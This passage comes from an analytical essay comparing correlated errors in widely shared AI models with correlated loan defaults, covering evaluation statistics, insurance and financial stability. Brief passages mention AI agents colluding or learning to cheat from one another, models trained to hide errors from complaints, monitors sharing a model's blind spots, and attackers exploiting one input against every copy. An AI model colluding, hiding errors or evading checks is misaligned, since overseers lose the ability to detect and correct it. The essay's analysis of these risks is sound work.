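That interval is correct for claims like those that arrived in March. But suppose that in one month out of fifty, claims arrive in a form the model handles badly, and it gets 20% of them wrong. Unless March was such a month, the test would give the same result whether or not such months occur. The formula uses only the variation among March's claims, so the interval can't reflect differences between months.

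Testing for longer helps, but slowly. If the firm sees T ordinary months and no bad one, and months are independent, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that bad months make up at most 1 − 0.05^(1/T) of the total. That limit is 95% after one month, 22% after a year, and 5% after five years. The firm would need more than twelve years of ordinary months to show that bad ones are rarer than one in fifty. Testing more claims each month doesn't lower the limit. Even after twelve years of ordinary months, the firm wouldn't know how high the error rate goes in a bad one.

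### Counting conditions instead of runs

The variance formula for a fleet gives the same result in a more general form. Suppose a firm tests a model in T periods, with n runs in each. Any two errors in the same period have correlation ρ, and errors in different periods are uncorrelated. The measured error rate then has variance

ρp(1 − p)/T + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(nT).

Adding runs within a period shrinks only the second term, so the firm needs more periods to shrink the first. With an error rate of 2%, a ρ of 0.01 and periods of one day, a million runs on one day estimate the long-run error rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. That is a hundred times what the usual formula gives, and about as precise as 100 independent runs. If the firm instead does 100 runs a day for 100 days, the standard error is 0.2 points, which makes the estimate seven times as precise with a hundredth of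 the runs.

A firm that did all its testing on one day can't discover this from its own data. Gagliardini and Gouriéroux (2003), in *Migration Correlation*, demonstrated the problem for corporate debt. They examined a common method of estimating how closely changes in companies' credit ratings, including defaults, move together. For defaults, the analyst counts the pairs of companies in which both defaulted in a given year, and compares their share of all pairs with the square of the default rate. If k of n companies default, that share is

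k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If k of n borrowers default, the estimated correlation is the share of pairs in which both default, minus (k/n)², all divided by (k/n)(1 − k/n). This simplifies to −1/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on k. With a million borrowers, the estimate is about −0.000001 in a boom or a slump, whatever the true correlation.

The method fails because the common factor takes only one value in a year, and once that value is fixed, the defaults are independent. A year with a 2% default rate looks the same whether the rate is 2% every year or swings between 1% and 20%. An analyst needs default rates from at least two dates to estimate the correlation, and many more to estimate it accurately. Rating agencies had records on about 10,000 companies and the French central bank on about 130,000, but both sets of records went back only 15 to 20 years.

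### Twenty years is a small sample

Estimates from such short records also tend to be too low. In *Estimating asset correlations from stock prices or default rates*, Düllmann, Küll and Kunisch (2008) simulated companies whose asset values had a known correlation, then estimated that correlation from the simulated data. Estimates based on yearly default rates were substantially too low on average, and those based on share prices were more accurate.

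This may partly explain why earlier studies produced such different estimates. A study of German companies used default rates and estimated correlations between 0.5% and 3.5%, while a study of US companies used share prices and estimated 10% to 26%. Some of the gap may be real, because the studies covered different companies. Frye's argument that asset values overstate the risk of joint default could explain more of it. A lender that chose the lower figures because they came from actual defaults would still have relied on a method that tends to underestimate correlation.

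Twenty years of data may contain fewer than twenty independent observations, because bad years tend to follow bad years. *Moment estimators for autocorrelated time series and their application to default correlations* (*Journal of Credit Risk*) adjusts for this and reports that the standard estimators often give correlations that are too low because they assume independence over time. An AI operator could make the same mistake by treating each day of testing as an independent observation. If the kind of inputs a fleet receives changes about once a month, a year of daily tests covers only about twelve conditions.

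### Error bars on benchmarks

AI researchers know that test results can be correlated, and some correct for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The usual standard error then assumes that the test's designers drew each question independently. Many benchmarks violate this by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one problem into several languages. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended a "clustered" standard error, which allows for correlation within each group, and calculated it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

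| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 |

The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio, which is Kish's design effect.

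The correction still assumes that the groups are independent. That is reasonable for passages chosen separately, but every question in a test run also shares a model version, a set of instructions and a date. If an evaluator tried to allow for this by treating the whole run as one group, Miller's formula would give a standard error of practically zero, because the scores' deviations from their own average cancel out. The same problem arises with a single year of defaults, as Gagliardini and Gouriéroux found.

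Practice has improved unevenly since then. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reported that benchmark results still rarely came with a measure of uncertainty, and argued that the usual error bars are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *evalci* (2026) described a software library for calculating clustered errors, and said the field had lacked a standard tool rather than new statistics. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) openly assumed that prompts are independent, because modelling the dependence would be complicated and the assumption worked well in its experiments.

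Others model the dependence directly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES, a method that represents how questions nest within larger groups and uses related results to inform each estimate. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a statistical guide, summarized in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The guide distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and recommends that evaluators state their assumptions.

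Most evaluators want to know how well a model answers questions like the ones in the test, and their methods suit that purpose, so it would be unfair to say that they simply assume independence. But even the broader of NIST's two measures covers only similar questions, and it is a mistake for a deployer to treat the result as a forecast for a month in which the questions are different.

### From one task to a whole fleet

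A deployer can estimate how many errors a fleet will make by multiplying the error rate per task by the number of tasks. This gives the right average if the rate comes from representative conditions, but it doesn't show how the errors will cluster.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a more careful method for failures too rare to show up in a small test. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

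1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. In practice a few queries account for much of the risk, so the researchers extrapolated from the ten most dangerous in the test set. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

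Multiplying the probabilities treats the outputs as independent once the queries are fixed. This is sensible because the model draws each output separately. The stronger assumption is that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note in a footnote that data from a trial release can correct for some mismatches, but not for changes over time.

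For someone who fears even one failure, independence is the cautious assumption. Suppose a fleet answers 1,000 queries a day and fails on 0.1% of them. If the failures are independent, at least one occurs on 63% of days. If they all fall on one day in ten, when the failure rate is 1%, at least one occurs on only about 10% of days. But those days average about ten failures each, a daily total that would almost never occur if failures were independent.

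### Audits of one deployment at a time

Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same AI model, and auditors test each hospital's system in the same quarter. Every audit finds an error rate close to 2%. Because the hospitals share a model and were tested in the same period, the thousand audits provide only one observation of the common factor. A new disease or a changed record format could later raise the error rate to 20% in all the hospitals at once.

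The audits would still be worth doing, because they could find a hospital whose staff had written poor instructions for the model or stopped checking its output. These are diversifiable risks, and an auditor can see them by looking at one hospital. To learn about the systematic risk, someone would have to combine results across hospitals and conditions, or create unusual conditions in a stress test.

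### Why insurers worry about a shared model

An insurer can promise each customer far more than it collects from that customer because few customers claim at once. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim over an AI error. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never get more than 150 claims in a year.

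If a widely used model also has a fault that leads half the firms to claim one year in 200, the average annual loss rises only to about $125 million. An insurer that knew the odds could cover that average by raising premiums by a quarter. But a year with those claims costs about $5 billion, or forty years of the higher premiums, and the insurer needs the money immediately. Ten years of its records would have a 95% chance of containing no such year.

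Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could bear a $400 million loss at one company but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder. He called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". CyberCube, which models risk for insurers, counts AI among the possible single points of failure.

Insurers can cover risks that aren't independent. They cover hurricanes, which damage thousands of houses at once, partly by spreading their policies over regions too far apart for one storm to hit them all. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in a white paper that AI failures lack such clear boundaries in place and time. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the broker warned a flawed model could cause losses across industries and countries.

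Buying from several AI providers may not restore the separation between risks. *AI Resilience* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) describes a report by Zurich Insurance and the university, which warns that seemingly independent systems can have the same weaknesses. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) includes shared infrastructure and data among the reasons.

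The common factor can also be a court ruling rather than a fault in a model. A September 2026 study of AI insurance by the research organization RAND, summarized by Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, lists "legal shock" alongside dependence on a common model. In a legal shock, one ruling makes a widespread practice unlawful and exposes many companies at the same time. Testing a model's accuracy would not reveal that risk.

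### Exclusions

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

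AI exclusions can be very broad. W.R. Berkley's covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claim could fall outside the policy merely because someone alleged that AI was involved. AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the new exclusions. Many may, like AIG, want the option of using them later. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

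Insurers have several reasons to withdraw from AI coverage, so their withdrawal doesn't establish that they consider AI errors highly correlated. In its filing, AIG cited the breadth of the technology and the likely growth in claims. Berkley's exclusion extends to executives who exaggerate their company's use of AI, which has little to do with shared model errors. RAND found that 60% of the generative AI lawsuits it examined concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. An insurer that believed AI errors were independent might still refuse to cover them if it couldn't estimate how often they would occur or how much they would cost.

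In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability and found that it failed three. CSIS names the three inconsistently, but both of its lists include the maximum possible loss, which depends heavily on correlation, and unequal information, because insurers can't see how their customers use AI. The Swiss Re Institute also warned of dependence on a few providers and very limited loss data, according to Reinsurance News.

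The companies that develop the models face a similar shortage of insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. A year later, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

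### New policies and old ones

Some insurers now sell explicit AI cover. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026. Armilla, which specializes in AI, offers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as false or inaccurate output, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Munich Re has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a target error rate for one defined deployment, and the policy pays if the model exceeds that rate.

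Payout limits and agreed error rates control the risk from each insured customer better than the risk that customers share. A $25 million limit caps each claim, but a thousand claims at that limit would total $25 billion. An agreed error rate has the same weakness as any test in ordinary conditions, because a change in the common factor could push many insured deployments above their agreed rates together. An insurer could limit its total payout for any one model or reinsure part of the risk, but it would first have to know which customers depend on that model.

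CSIS expects the market for AI insurance to develop like cyber insurance, which began with narrow policies in the late 1990s and took about twenty years to mature. It argues that AI will be harder to insure because a faulty model could affect all its users, whereas a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. This seems to overstate the difference, since CSIS itself compares AI faults to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and RAND notes that a flaw in common software can expose many companies at once. Cyber insurers have therefore sold cover for years despite some shared risk.

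Governments have sometimes stepped in when shared losses threatened to be too large for private insurers. The US has provided a backstop for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002. CSIS recommends preparing one for correlated AI losses.

Much of insurers' exposure to AI may already be in older policies that neither include nor exclude it. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that such policies held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents and that no one had priced it. AIUC sells insurance that explicitly covers AI, so it has an interest in a high figure. But in a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the market's trade association found that insurers collected little data on AI use when they sold policies. An insurer that doesn't know which models its customers use can't add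 up the claims that a fault in one model would cause.

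## Differences that make shared AI errors easier to contain than loan losses

A fault in a widely used AI model could cause thousands of insurance claims at once, much as the fall in house prices caused defaults across the country. But an AI fault is often easier to deal with, because a developer can repair many copies at once and can test a model under conditions that haven't occurred yet. Most AI errors also don't cause further errors, and a shared model may be accurate enough to be worth using even though its errors are correlated.

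### Repairing every copy at once

A mortgage lender has to handle defaults one at a time, either agreeing new terms with the borrower or taking the house and selling it. When an AI developer corrects a model's parameters, the correction applies to every copy the developer runs. OpenAI, for example, had replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o about five days after starting to release it.

An operator can also detect a fault sooner in a large fleet than in a small one. Suppose a model normally gets 1% of cases wrong, ordinary errors are independent, and a fault doubles the error rate. After 900 cases, the operator would expect 9 errors without the fault and 18 with it, a gap of three standard deviations. If each copy handles one case a day, a fleet of 10,000 copies handles 900 cases in about two hours, while a fleet of ten would need three months.

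This calculation assumes that someone checks each result promptly and combines the results from all the deployments. But an insurer may not discover an invalid payment until an audit months later, and companies that use the same model have little reason to tell each other about their mistakes.

Repairing a model also doesn't undo its past errors. Suppose a bank has spent a year lending on valuations that were 10% too high. Correcting the model will fix future valuations, but the bank will still hold a year's worth of loans with too little collateral. If those borrowers default, the bank will have to deal with them one at a time.

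A developer can't directly correct every copy of an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it have to install the corrected version themselves. Cecchetti and colleagues mention the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update from a single source brought down millions of Windows devices, and each one had to be fixed manually.

That outage and the GPT-4o episode both began with an update, so updates can introduce shared faults as well as repair them. A bad repair affects every copy of a model, while bad terms agreed with one borrower affect only that loan. Cecchetti and colleagues warn of another danger, that investors who learn of a flaw in a model may rush to sell whatever they bought on its advice. A quick repair wouldn't stop them, because they have already acted on that advice.

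### Rehearsing bad conditions

A developer can give an AI model almost any input before release and repeat the test as often as it likes, whereas no one can make house prices fall by 30% to see which borrowers default. In Vasicek's model, a lender has to wait for the common factor to take a bad value, but an AI tester can often choose the value and measure the failure rate directly. Shared parameters help because testing one copy gives information about all the others.

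Such a test shows how badly a model would do in given conditions, but not how often those conditions will arise. If Foote and colleagues are right, investors before 2008 misjudged the chance of a large fall in house prices rather than its effects.

Testers also have to think of the right conditions. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, describe the Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents were less inclined than people to follow the crowd. The researchers repeated a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals, with four language models in place of the people. Each trader received a coloured signal about whether an asset was likely to be worth a lot or a little. The models did well when the colours were neutral and when green meant a high value and red a low one. When the researchers thought to swap green and red, an inexpensive test, the models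 made very few rational decisions.

In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, every order the AI traders placed after reading ordinary, mixed market commentary pushed the price towards the asset's true value. When they read commentary that falsely called the asset overvalued, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A firm that had tested these models only with ordinary commentary would not have found these errors.

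Regulators might be able to rehearse a whole crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, propose that an authority's AI system query banks' and funds' systems about how they would respond to a planned intervention. The authority would combine the answers, send the result back and repeat the process until it could estimate the final effect. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with firms, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect an AI version to be much faster and allow more than two rounds.

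They are less hopeful that AI can predict crises. The details differ from one crisis to the next, and officials often don't know in advance how they will respond. A rehearsal therefore depends on assumptions about people as well as on how the models behave.

### Errors that stay where they happen

Two copies of a model may mistranslate menus in the same way because they share a flaw, but one copy's error doesn't cause the other's. In 2008, by contrast, forced sales passed losses from one fund to another. Shared AI errors therefore often create systematic risk (many copies fail for the same reason) without much systemic risk (one failure causes others).

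AI errors can still spread in some cases. Vaid found that agents that work together can pick up cheating from one another. AI that trades in financial markets can also spread losses, because each trade can move the price for every other trader.

Many current uses of AI in banking don't have this effect. Cecchetti and colleagues cite 2024 data from the European Banking Authority showing that banks used AI most often for tasks such as customer support, fraud detection, money laundering checks, and grouping clients or transactions. Asset managers mainly used it to support human decisions.

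Officials are more concerned about AI agents that trade by themselves. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that such agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that they might collude and threaten liquidity, meaning traders' readiness to buy and sell on demand (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

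Cecchetti and colleagues made the most systematic list of the ways AI could add to systemic risk. They compared eleven features of AI with five sources of systemic risk, such as leverage and common exposures, and marked which features could create or worsen each source. Model uniformity, the use of similar models by many institutions, could create or worsen four of the five. The researchers relied on their own judgment and deliberately didn't rate how strong each effect is. They also note that flash crashes, the sudden price falls often linked to algorithmic trading, have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly.

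### A model of a run

Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to show how AI could make a crisis more likely. Each trader chooses to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding a crisis is greater than c/b. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run is larger than θ, which measures the system's resilience.

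The traders don't know resilience θ exactly, and each gets a slightly different private signal about it. In equilibrium, a trader whose signal is on the borderline between running and staying thinks the share of others who will run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If everyone who tries to get out succeeds, the chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, so traders run when θ is below c/b.

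The researchers then assume that AI traders always get out in time and that human traders succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of traders that are AI, a crisis happens whenever resilience is below

θ* = (c/b)·[(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and people get out 60% of the time. With only human traders, the system fails if its resilience is below 0.30. That threshold rises to 0.40 if half the traders are AI and to 0.50 if they all are, because people's slowness protects the system and replacing them with faster traders removes some of that protection.

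Each AI trader in this calculation correctly makes the best choice for itself, so improving the models' accuracy would not remove the danger. If the private signals become more precise, the threshold stays the same, but the response becomes all or nothing. If traders also share a sufficiently precise public signal, both a general run and general calm can be self-fulfilling, and a little coordinated misinformation could move the market from one to the other. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce everyday volatility but make extreme events worse.

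The model uses no data, and its main result depends on people being slow. Many firms already trade with conventional algorithms. If these exit almost as fast as AI would, p is close to 1 and replacing them with AI hardly changes the threshold. The model also leaves out the profit from buying at low prices during a panic, which might lead some AI traders to buy and so steady the market.

### Evidence from fund holdings

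Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to estimate the size of such effects. They used the quarterly reports that large US investment managers must file, which covered 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. For the main comparison, they measured how similar the portfolios of managers with at least $500 million were before and after late 2016, when they judge that asset managers began using deep learning.

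| | 2013–2016 | Late 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of two portfolios (0 = no shared holdings, 1 = same proportions) | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Overlap in the ten largest holdings | 37.7% | 51.9% |

Similarity rose to 0.131 in the middle of 2020, during the COVID-19 crisis.

Meng and Chen then estimated how much AI amplifies losses in a crash. In their model, a shared error moves prices, the price change affects the real economy, and AI systems retrained on the new data repeat the error. If each round adds a fraction r of the previous round's loss, the total loss is 1/(1 − r) times the initial loss. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes losses in a crash 18% to 54% larger.

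The holdings data are real, but there are several reasons to doubt this estimate. Meng and Chen couldn't see which managers used AI, and relied partly on how often company filings mentioned it. Index funds or the rapid growth of a few technology companies may also have made portfolios more similar. The researchers checked for both but acknowledge that they can't rule out every other explanation. Quarterly reports can't show traders reacting to one another within a day, and the paper's figures for intraday price movements came from its model.

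The formula for r also has a problem. It divides by price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. AI adoption lowers price impact in the model, so r rises. The paper describes this drop in price impact as a loss of market depth, but its list of parameters defines price impact as the inverse of depth. By that definition, AI makes the market deeper, which should normally reduce the damage from forced sales. The range of 18% to 54% is therefore weak evidence of how much AI would amplify a crash.

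Experiments on herding don't settle the question either. Hansen and Lee's AI agents based 61% to 97% of their decisions on their own information, compared with 46% to 51% for the finance professionals. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, cites another study in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had put in the models' instructions. None of the studies it reviewed measured herding among agents trading in live markets. Nagaraj and Lee add that no experiment has tested whether herding among AI agents increases under market stress, when it would do the most damage.

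### When accuracy is worth the correlation

A shared model may make so few errors that its users are still better off, even if those errors coincide. Suppose a shared model fails 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between its copies' hidden scores, while the separate systems that could be used instead each fail 5% of the time. The table compares them using Vasicek's formula, with 10,000 members in the independent case and a very large pool in the others.

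| Share that fails | Shared model, 1% failure rate, r = 0.5 | Separate systems, 5% failure rate, independent | Separate systems, 5% failure rate, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Median period | 0.05% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Worst 1 period in 100 | 17% | 5.5% | 25% |
| Worst 1 period in 1,000 | 42% | 5.7% | 38% |

On average, the shared model causes a fifth as many failures as the independent systems, and it causes fewer in about 19 periods out of 20. But in the worst 1 period in 1,000, 42% of its copies fail together.

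Whether a shared model is better than less accurate systems that fail separately depends on how damage grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If twice as many failures do twice the damage, the shared model does a fifth as much damage on average as the separate systems. If damage grows with the square of the share that fails, so that doubling the failures quadruples the damage, the shared model does about half as much. If damage grows with the cube, it does about three times as much. A translation service should probably choose the shared model, while a power grid operator might prefer the separate systems.

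That choice assumes that separate systems are independent, which measurements of models from different developers make doubtful. If their hidden scores have a correlation of only 0.2, 38% of the less accurate systems fail in the worst 1 period in 1,000, almost as many as with the shared model. They also do worse than the shared model in the median period and in the worst 1 in 100. Giving up accuracy for a small reduction in correlation can therefore be a mistake, even for someone who mainly wants to avoid large joint failures.

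Better models may also make more similar decisions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, removed each model's usual response to mispricing, and compared what was left. These remainders agreed more closely between more capable models, while having the same developer made no clear difference. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. But this floor is ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between models and σ² is the variance of a single model, so more capable models lower it if σ² falls by a larger proportion than ρ rises. Standard benchmarks don't measure ρ or σ².

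### Who gains when employers share an algorithm

In hiring, for example, separate judgments can beat a shared one even when each is less accurate. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, analysed a market with more applicants than jobs. Every firm wants the same applicants but sees only a score for each, equal to the applicant's true value plus an error. Firms make offers to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Either all firms use one algorithm and see the same scores, or each firm evaluates applicants separately, with independent errors.

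When firms evaluate applicants separately, an applicant gets a job if their highest score passes the cutoff. With many firms, almost every applicant's highest score exceeds their true value by about the same amount. The highest scores therefore rank applicants almost exactly by true value, and the firms together hire nearly all the best applicants even though each firm judges poorly. Peng and Garg proved this for errors whose extremes are rare enough, including errors that follow a bell curve. If all the firms use one algorithm, its errors remain no matter how many firms there are. Enough separate evaluators can therefore choose better than a shared algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one of them.

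Because the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which applicants are shut out, but not how many. A strong applicant with an unlucky score gets no job anywhere, whereas with separate evaluations they would almost certainly have found one. Those who are hired do better with a shared algorithm, though, as in the simulations by Kim and colleagues. In Peng and Garg's model, they all get their first choice.

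A shared algorithm also makes extra applications useless in this model, whereas in Kim and colleagues' simulations it only made them less useful. Extra applications help when firms evaluate applicants separately. If some people can then apply to more firms than others, weaker applicants may take jobs from stronger ones, and firms lose part of the benefit of judging separately. Peng and Garg's simulations supported all three results when many applicants preferred the same firms.

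The proof doesn't cover markets in which firms want different kinds of people or the number of jobs can change, and it doesn't address bias against particular groups. Its most important assumption here is that separate evaluations have independent errors. Suppose instead that the firms use different models whose errors have correlation ρ. As before, the part of the error unique to each model stops mattering when there are many firms, but the shared part remains. If the errors follow a bell curve, the firms should prefer one algorithm when the variance of its errors is less than ρ times the variance of each separate model's errors.

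In the résumé test by Kim and colleagues, the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, a shared algorithm would be better for firms if the standard deviation of its errors were at least a fifth smaller. If the errors of the firms' evaluators had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation would have to be more than two-thirds smaller.

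## Differences that make shared AI errors harder to contain than loan losses

Systematic risk in a mortgage pool causes losses mostly when house prices fall, but a shared hiring algorithm can reject the same good applicant at every firm without any recession, bad day or change in its inputs. Shared AI errors can also be harder to contain because people may not notice them, and hardly anyone has priced them or set money aside for them. Attackers can search for these errors, and copies of an AI model that pursue goals might deliberately cause harm together.

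### Harm on ordinary days

Suppose a claims model refuses 1,000 valid claims on one day in every hundred and makes no errors on the other days. A second model refuses ten valid claims every day. Both refuse 1,000 valid claims per hundred days, but the standard deviation of the daily total is about 100 for the first model and zero for the second. Portfolio theory measures risk by variation around the mean, so by that measure the second model has no risk.

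Finance has constant biases too. A lender who expects 2% of borrowers to default when 3% will loses money even in ordinary years. Lenders manage expected losses through pricing rather than diversification. Nagaraj and Lee explain that banks charge enough interest to cover the losses they expect, set aside reserves for them, and hold capital against larger losses. An AI operator who knows about a constant bias can similarly budget for it, or correct it. Once found, a constant bias is probably easier to manage than a fault that comes and goes.

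The operator's budget doesn't help the people who bear the errors. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all five refuse the same good applicant about once in three million cases. If they use one model and see the same information, this happens once in twenty cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore measures how often all the models in a group fail the same person, as well as each model's own error rate. Daily totals wouldn't reveal the problem, because they can stay steady while the same people are wrongly refused every time.

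Small errors can also build up as one system's output becomes another's input. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions from the original articles, but fewer than 60% from the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and some of the styles, such as humour or writing for teenagers, would lead a human writer to drop facts too. The experiment still shows how a loss of about 6% per rewrite, which an editor might accept once, becomes serious after eight.

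### Errors that nobody records

A lender notices a default because it expects a payment on a certain date. Someone who asks an AI model to summarize a lease or recommend a pension often has nothing to compare the answer with. If the summary omits a clause or the recommendation favours one company, they may never find out.

This makes error records misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 errors a day and users notice half of them. If the developer fixes the cause of every complaint, complaints fall to zero but 50 errors a day remain. Training a model to avoid complaints could also replace noticeable errors with hidden ones. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that machine learning is better at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than at the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. As institutions come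 to rely on it, their measurements could keep improving while people lose influence over what happens. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Shared errors among language models may be especially hard to see. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, was obvious. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* argues that language models, by contrast, are harder to monitor because they share implicit assumptions. *The Self Driving Portfolio* warns that AI reviewers built on the same model may miss the errors too.

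Nagaraj and Lee's version of a loan's recovery rate is the chance of detecting a harmful action in time multiplied by the chance of correcting it once detected. If those chances are 90% and 80%, the operator recovers from 72% of harmful actions. If the checker shares the first model's fault and detects only 30%, the operator recovers from 24%. The share of harmful actions left uncorrected rises from 28% to 76%, although the first model makes no more errors than before.

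Lending has hidden errors as well. A bank that refuses a reliable borrower never learns that the borrower would have repaid, and a fraudulent mortgage can look sound for years. But many AI outputs are eventually tested, as when a program crashes, a house sells or a forecast proves right or wrong. Whether errors stay hidden therefore depends more on the task than on whether a person or a model does it. Operators can also keep records of old answers and run the same cases through a corrected model.

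Independent human work provides another check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns that this check could weaken if human forecasters use AI more and lose some of their independence and expertise.

### Few prices and little capital

Before 2008, an investor who distrusted mortgage ratings could buy a credit default swap and profit if the securities failed. The price of the swap gave everyone else a rough idea of the risk. Banks also held capital against loan losses, though often far too little. No comparable market lets investors bet that a widely used AI model will fail. Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors. Premiums range from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, but a premium set for one customer doesn't measure the risk that thousands will claim together.

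Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital can't do for AI agents what it does for loans, because it relies on three properties of financial losses:

- **A common unit.** Banks can add up losses in dollars, but there is no agreed rate for converting a leaked medical record into dollars or into a broken regulation.
- **A general-purpose buffer.** A dollar of capital can absorb a loss from any loan. Protections against AI errors are specialized, so a firm can't use spare staff who review payments to restore a deleted database.
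- **Reversibility.** Later income can make good a loss of money. No reserve can make leaked data secret again.

They derive a stronger result from the third property, that no amount of spending on detection or recovery can make up for a failure to prevent irreversible harm. But the proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. That assumption doesn't hold for a firm that requires a person to approve each large payment before it leaves the bank. Many AI errors also cost only money, and ordinary capital can cover those.

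It may be unclear whose capital should cover the loss. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent intended a harm or could reasonably have expected it, the law may hold neither liable. When several agents contribute, a court also has to divide responsibility. Existing law can help with that, for example by letting a victim recover the whole sum from any one liable party, but only if someone is liable.

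The absence of prices for the risk of AI errors has one advantage. Banks held mortgage securities with hardly any capital because the securities were rated AAA, so relying on a wrong price did more damage than admitting that the risk was unknown might have done. Nobody has yet borrowed a comparable amount on the strength of AI reliability ratings.

### Attackers choose the bad day

An attacker can look for an input that makes a model fail and then use it against every copy, whereas no one aims a fall in house prices at the borrowers it will hurt most.

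Suppose a model fails on one ordinary input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and 10,000 copies of the model that together handle 10,000 cases a day will fail about once every hundred days. An attacker who finds one such input could submit it to every copy on the same day. Even an accurate error rate for random inputs therefore doesn't limit the damage from inputs that someone has chosen.

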